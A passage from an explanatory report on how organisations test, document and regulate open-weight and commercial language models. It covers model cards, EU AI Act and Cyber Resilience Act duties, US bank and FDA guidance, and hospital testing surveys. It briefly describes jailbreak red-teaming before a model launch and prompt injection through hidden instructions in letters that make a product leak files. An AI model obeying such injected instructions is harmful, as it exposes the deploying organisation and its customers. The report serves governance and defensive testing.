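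An adopter may prefer to compare models at equal cost. At the average prices in Menlo's report, the same money buys about 5.4 times as many tokens from an open model. The insurer could use the extra tokens to generate several summaries and keep the best one, but only if it had a reliable way to choose. The comparison should also include the cost of staff and idle machines.

Scores from different testers are seldom comparable. CAISI warns that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It attributes this to differences in instructions, agent programs and token budgets. If a buyer takes one model's score from CAISI and another's from that model's developer, the difference may reflect how the models were tested as much as how capable they are.

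The tester should also run both systems in the same week and record the exact versions. If the vendor changes its filters a month later, the commercial system may need retesting, but the result for the pinned open-weight model remains valid.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card typically describes a model's training, intended uses, evaluation scores and limitations. Vendors of commercial models often publish a system card instead, which can also cover the filters, monitoring and safety tests of the complete service. These names aren't always used this way, though. The "model cards" in Amazon's Bedrock catalogue mainly give technical limits and dates.

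Developers of open-weight models have a reason to write narrower documents, because they don't know which filters or tools each adopter will add. They can still test the model without filters or tools, which is how many adopters will run it.

Two releases from June 2026 show how the published evidence can differ. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Z.ai published capability scores and recommended settings but, according to CAISI, no results on hacking ability, agent security or safeguards.

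Anthropic reported much more about safeguards. It said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, outside organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's protections before launch. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic acknowledged that narrower jailbreaks existed and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

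This evidence helps a buyer, but the buyer can't check most of it. The testing focused on misuse by the user, particularly for hacking, which isn't the insurer's main worry. Testers found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, but that doesn't measure how often a fraudster's email would succeed. The tests before launch covered the original filters, which Anthropic supplemented three weeks later. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

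Z.ai's evidence was thinner but easier for others to test. The company placed GLM-5.2's programming ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI ran the weights on PortBench and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6, though it agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for programming at the time. An adopter who relied only on the developer's description would have overestimated the model.

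CAISI also supplied the missing hijacking results, but its report is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release. Anyone who adopted GLM-5.2 in the first three weeks had to test for hijacking themselves or go without the results. Most open-weight models never receive such a thorough government evaluation, and the fine-tuned and quantised copies that many adopters run are even less likely to receive one.

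For either kind of release, before reading the model card, the insurer can briefly list the facts it needs: how the model handles hidden instructions, long files and each of its customers' languages, and which version and filters the developer tested. Any fact missing from the card goes into the registry as a test for the insurer to run. The insurer should also save a dated copy of the card, since the publisher can edit the online version after the purchase.

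## What must organisations do by law, and what do they do in practice?

Most of the tests and records described so far are good practice, but the law does not require them. Legal duties are heavier for organisations that build or sell AI systems than for those that only use them, and heaviest when a system affects people's health, money or rights. The insurer therefore has to work out which of these roles it has to know which rules apply, and few of those rules mention open weights.

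### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and requires disclosure that some others, such as chatbots, are AI. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the Act sets no obligations for the remaining minimal-risk systems, which an early estimate put at 85% of all AI systems.

The high-risk list includes software that assesses risks or sets prices for people's life or health insurance. It doesn't include summarising claims letters, so the insurer's summariser is probably a minimal-risk system. If the insurer used the same model to help price health policies, that system would be high-risk, whether or not the weights were open.

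The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date for uses on this list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. New weights might count as a significant design change, so an insurer with an older pricing system should get legal advice before it updates the model.

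Under the European Union's AI Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers to follow the instructions that come with the system and to assign competent, trained people to oversee it. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and, if it appears dangerous, stop using it and warn the provider. Article 26 doesn't require deployers to measure the system's accuracy on their own cases or to test its security by attacking it themselves.

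Those duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. The provider of a high-risk system must test it before release, document how it works, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Security includes resistance to tampered models and to inputs designed to cause mistakes. A provider that later makes substantial changes to the system may have to repeat the formal assessment.

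Some rules already apply to ordinary systems. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though since the July amendment they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Providers of systems that generate text or images must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, with some exceptions for editing aids. Systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. An insurer whose own application writes replies to customers should check whether the marking duty applies to it.

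Since the same date, the Act has banned providers from offering systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An adopter that builds an image generator on an open-weight model therefore has to test its filters and fix known ways to bypass them. The European Union's amendment requires these fixes to be reasonable for the particular system, and lists open-source release as one factor to consider.

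The amendment also lets deployers and providers of any AI system process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The insurer can usually avoid using such data by testing with invented letters.

### When an adopter becomes a provider

Under the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. If the insurer builds its own claims application around a downloaded model and uses it under its own name, the insurer is the provider of that system, even if it never changes the model's weights. The same is true if it builds the application around a commercial model. If it buys a finished application, the vendor is the provider and the insurer is only the deployer.

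This distinction matters little for a minimal-risk summariser but a lot for a health-pricing tool. An insurer that builds such a tool has the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

Under Article 25, an organisation also becomes the provider of someone else's system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. The original provider must then give the new provider the information it needs to comply, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The July amendment added fines for original providers that fail to supply this information.

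It takes much more to become the provider of the model itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that this happens when someone modifies a general-purpose model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would have needed about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning it once on 100,000 letters of 500 tokens each would take the insurer about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

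The insurer would therefore not become the model's provider, even though its fine-tuning could remove much of the model's safety training. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

Cooley explains that the Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from certain duties to document the model and inform the companies that build on it. These providers must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption requires a genuinely open licence and doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Adopters of smaller open models may therefore receive less information than a commercial vendor would have to give them, and must find out more through their own tests.

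The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that these duties apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. That includes Chinese developers, though authorities may find it hard to enforce a decision against a company with no European office.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

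The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers. An insurer that runs a summariser only for its own staff isn't selling a product, so it has no duties under the CRA. A company that sells the same summariser to other insurers to install on their own machines is a manufacturer, so the duties apply to it.

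Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, explains that the CRA usually doesn't cover software running remotely. This probably excludes most hosts of open-weight models. However, the CRA does cover remote processing that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer developed it or had it developed. If a phone app sends photographs of damaged cars to the seller's own server, for example, the CRA could cover that server.

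It is less clear whether a file of weights is itself a product. The CRA defines software as computer code. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) describes computer code as instructions for a computer. Weights are numbers, not instructions, so they fit this description badly. But a product that contains weights also contains ordinary code to run them, so it falls under the CRA anyway. The uncertainty mainly affects developers that publish only the weights.

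Many of those developers would be outside the CRA for another reason. Orrick explains that free, openly shared software normally doesn't count as placed on the market, although it can if the publisher uses it to make money from other products or services. Manufacturers that build free components into a product aren't responsible for each component's own compliance, but they must check the components with due care, and the whole product must comply. For example, the maker of a claims summariser that uses vLLM would be responsible for checking vLLM for flaws.

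So far, only the reporting duties apply. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11 2026* (2026) notes that these duties also cover products already on the market. The 24 and 72 hours run from when the manufacturer becomes reasonably certain of the exploitation. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the official reporting platform doesn't yet record that moment for exploited flaws, so manufacturers need to record it themselves.

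The other duties begin on 11 December 2027. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) summarises them as a process in which manufacturers must list the product's components, document its flaws and fix them without delay, test it regularly, and distribute updates securely. Orrick adds that manufacturers must review whether new threats call for new tests, rather than just repeat the same ones at intervals. A fixed collection of saved attacks would therefore not satisfy the rule by itself.

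The CRA normally requires manufacturers to handle flaws in a product for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The period is the same whether the product uses an open-weight or a commercial model. A manufacturer that builds on open weights can keep the same model throughout, but may have to repair it without the developer's help. One that relies on a commercial model with a typical life of 18 months would have to replace it at least three times in five years.

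Replacing the weights can count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its security risks. The new version is then legally a new product and needs a new assessment, though the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests of unchanged parts. Variants with different components or configurations can also be separate products. A manufacturer that offers 4-bit and 8-bit versions may reuse its risk assessment only if the difference doesn't affect security, and it would have to test whether it does.

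The CRA was not written with learned behaviour in mind. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for a robot-security company, notes that it mentions AI only to refer to the AI Act, and he leaves open whether prompt injection fits the CRA's obligations. A hidden instruction that makes a product leak files looks like an exploitable flaw. But the manufacturer would have to report it only if there were reliable evidence that a malicious actor had used it, so an attack that succeeds in 12 of 200 laboratory attempts would not by itself require a report.

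A third law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), is more immediate for insurers in the EU. Since January 2025, it has required insurers and other financial firms to keep an inventory of their computer systems, test those systems regularly, report major incidents and keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers. A commercial model service would normally appear in that register, but a free download involves no such contract. An insurer that relied on the register alone to find its models could therefore overlook a downloaded one.

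### Guidance for US banks

American bank supervisors were publishing advice on testing models long before language models existed. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and other supervisors jointly replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It includes much of what earlier sections recommend: banks should state a model's purpose, validate the model before first use, compare its output with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. It also recommends that banks keep an inventory of models and have them reviewed by experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to force changes.

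But a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's conventional model for estimating the chance of a loan default, but not its language model for summarising letters. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the regulator of national banks, also withdraws the older handbook on the subject. It says the regulator plans to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

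Banks still need controls when they run language models, because these tools remain subject to general expectations for risk management, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, although supervisors can act against unsafe practices. Supervisors expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance doesn't mention open weights. Its section on vendors says a bank should validate a purchased model even if it doesn't receive the model's code, data or methods. A bank that voluntarily applied this advice to language models would therefore test both commercial and open-weight ones.

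### Planned updates to medical devices

Makers of medical devices in the United States normally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers who want to retrain their AI software every few months. Since December 2022, the law has let makers agree such changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

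The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application. An update that departs from the plan may need one.

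Suppose a company sells software that reads breast scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model each year on new scans from named hospitals, and to release the retrained model only if it misses no more than one additional cancer in 100, overall and in each age group. The company would have to test enough cases to show this, as in any non-inferiority test. Replacing the base model with a newer one would probably not fit the plan, because the changes must be specific and the company must be able to verify them.

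The same rules apply to open-weight and commercial models, but a maker can more easily promise to control changes when it holds the weights. If the device depends on a vendor's service, the maker has to make sure the vendor can't change or retire the model outside the plan. This arrangement applies to the device's maker, not to a hospital that downloads a model to summarise its own letters, though the plan is still a good example of an update policy for the hospital.

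| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Testing | Records | Updates | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly by the provider | Technical documents; logs for at least six months | New assessment after a substantial modification | Same for systems; fewer duties for some open-source model providers |
| CRA | Reporting applies now, the rest from December 2027 | Regular, with reviews of the tests themselves | Risk assessment, component list, known flaws | Security fixes, normally for five years | Same for products; free software often exempt |
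| US bank guidance | Current, not binding, excludes generative AI | Validation before use, then monitoring | Model inventory and documentation | Review when performance or use changes | No distinction |
| FDA change plans | Available to device makers | As the authorised protocol specifies | The plan and evidence for each update | No new application if the update follows the plan | No distinction |

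### What surveys show about adopters

No academic or official survey appears to have asked both adopters of open-weight models and buyers of commercial models how they test and update them. The closest evidence comes from companies and trade media. In VentureBeat's small survey, more than a quarter of enterprises were unsure which of their models were open-weight. This is evidence of poor inventories, but it doesn't show how many of the models had gone untested. Mozilla and SlashData asked developers whether their models were in production, and Menlo asked whether they fine-tuned them, but neither figure measures testing.

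In IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*, security expert Wieczorek says that people rushing to adopt AI are "moving too fast" and not fully inspecting the models they bring in. This may well be true, but it is one person's view, and the rush he describes isn't limited to open-weight models.

There is better evidence for older kinds of AI in hospitals. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% used predictive models, for instance to estimate which patients might deteriorate. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

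Most of these hospitals, 79%, used models from the company that supplied their electronic records, and evidently not all of them tested those models locally. Hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to test locally, as were wealthier hospitals and members of larger health systems. The hospitals reported their own behaviour, and a "yes" could mean anything from a careful study to a quick check. The survey also predates most hospitals' use of language models.

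For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms, including insurers. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI technologies they used, while 46% said they partly understood them. The regulators linked this partly to models from outside suppliers, which firms understood less well than their own. These figures don't measure testing, but a firm that doesn't know how a model works will find it harder to choose the right tests.

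### Two published hospital procedures

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has published one of the clearer procedures. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) describes four stages. A team first develops the model, then runs it on current patients without showing the results to doctors. The team next tests whether using the model improves care, and only then releases it generally. A committee reviews the evidence between stages, and monitoring continues after release. Duke was managing 52 models this way when the paper was written.

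The silent stage is the same idea as the insurer's shadow test, and the committee does the job that bank supervisors assign to independent experts. Duke's central list of models matches the inventory that the supervisors' guidance recommends. The procedure therefore compares well with official advice on accuracy and oversight, and it predates the latest version of that advice by four years.

Stanford Health Care puts more weight on deciding whether to use a model at all. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes an assessment that combines an ethical review, simulations of how much a model would help, financial projections and a monitoring plan. An accurate model may be of no use if the hospital has too few nurses to act on its warnings. Stanford assessed six systems, two of which had moved on to planning and implementation.

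Both procedures were developed for models that help predict or guide care, so they aren't complete templates for the insurer. An instruction hidden in a letter can't hijack a model that returns a risk score from a patient's records. An organisation adopting an open-weight language model would have to add hijacking tests, checks of the downloaded files and a schedule for patching the serving software. Duke and Stanford are also large academic hospitals with research staff, so their procedures show what a well-resourced organisation can do rather than common practice.

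### Is there a "governance gap"?

The phrase has at least two meanings. Maor applies it to adopters, arguing that many organisations adopt open-weight models without addressing the risks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses it to mean a lack of common standards for developers deciding whether a model is safe to release. It found large differences between developers' safety practices. Those differences give adopters a reason to test models themselves, but they don't show that adopters are failing to do so.

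Maor's claim is plausible in its basic form, since the incomplete inventories, exposed servers and weak default settings described earlier suggest that some operators neglect basic security. But this evidence does not show how common the neglect is, because the surveys are small and nobody knows how many of the exposed servers belonged to serious deployments.

There is much weaker evidence that adopters of open-weight models are more careless than other organisations. Many hospitals that bought predictive models from vendors never tested them on their own patients, and hospitals that built their own models tested more. Organisations that self-host language models may resemble the builders, since they need engineers to run the models at all. Or they may connect a downloaded model to customer data within days, with little testing. Without a survey comparing open-weight adopters with other organisations,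 either could be true.

A commercial vendor's safeguards remain in place even if the buyer never tests the model. The insurer could therefore test its open-weight model as often as its competitors test their commercial ones and still be less well protected.

The law does little to correct this at present. The AI Act's high-risk requirements are a year or more away, the CRA doesn't cover software that an organisation builds only for itself, and the American bank guidance excludes language models. DORA binds European insurers, but it applies to all their computer systems and has no specific test of whether a model follows a fraudster's instructions.

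A better survey would ask both groups for evidence instead of opinions: a list of the models in use, the date and size of the last test on the organisation's own cases, and the number of days it took to install the last critical patch. Supervisors of banks and insurers are best placed to collect this, because they can require answers and check them against the firms' records.
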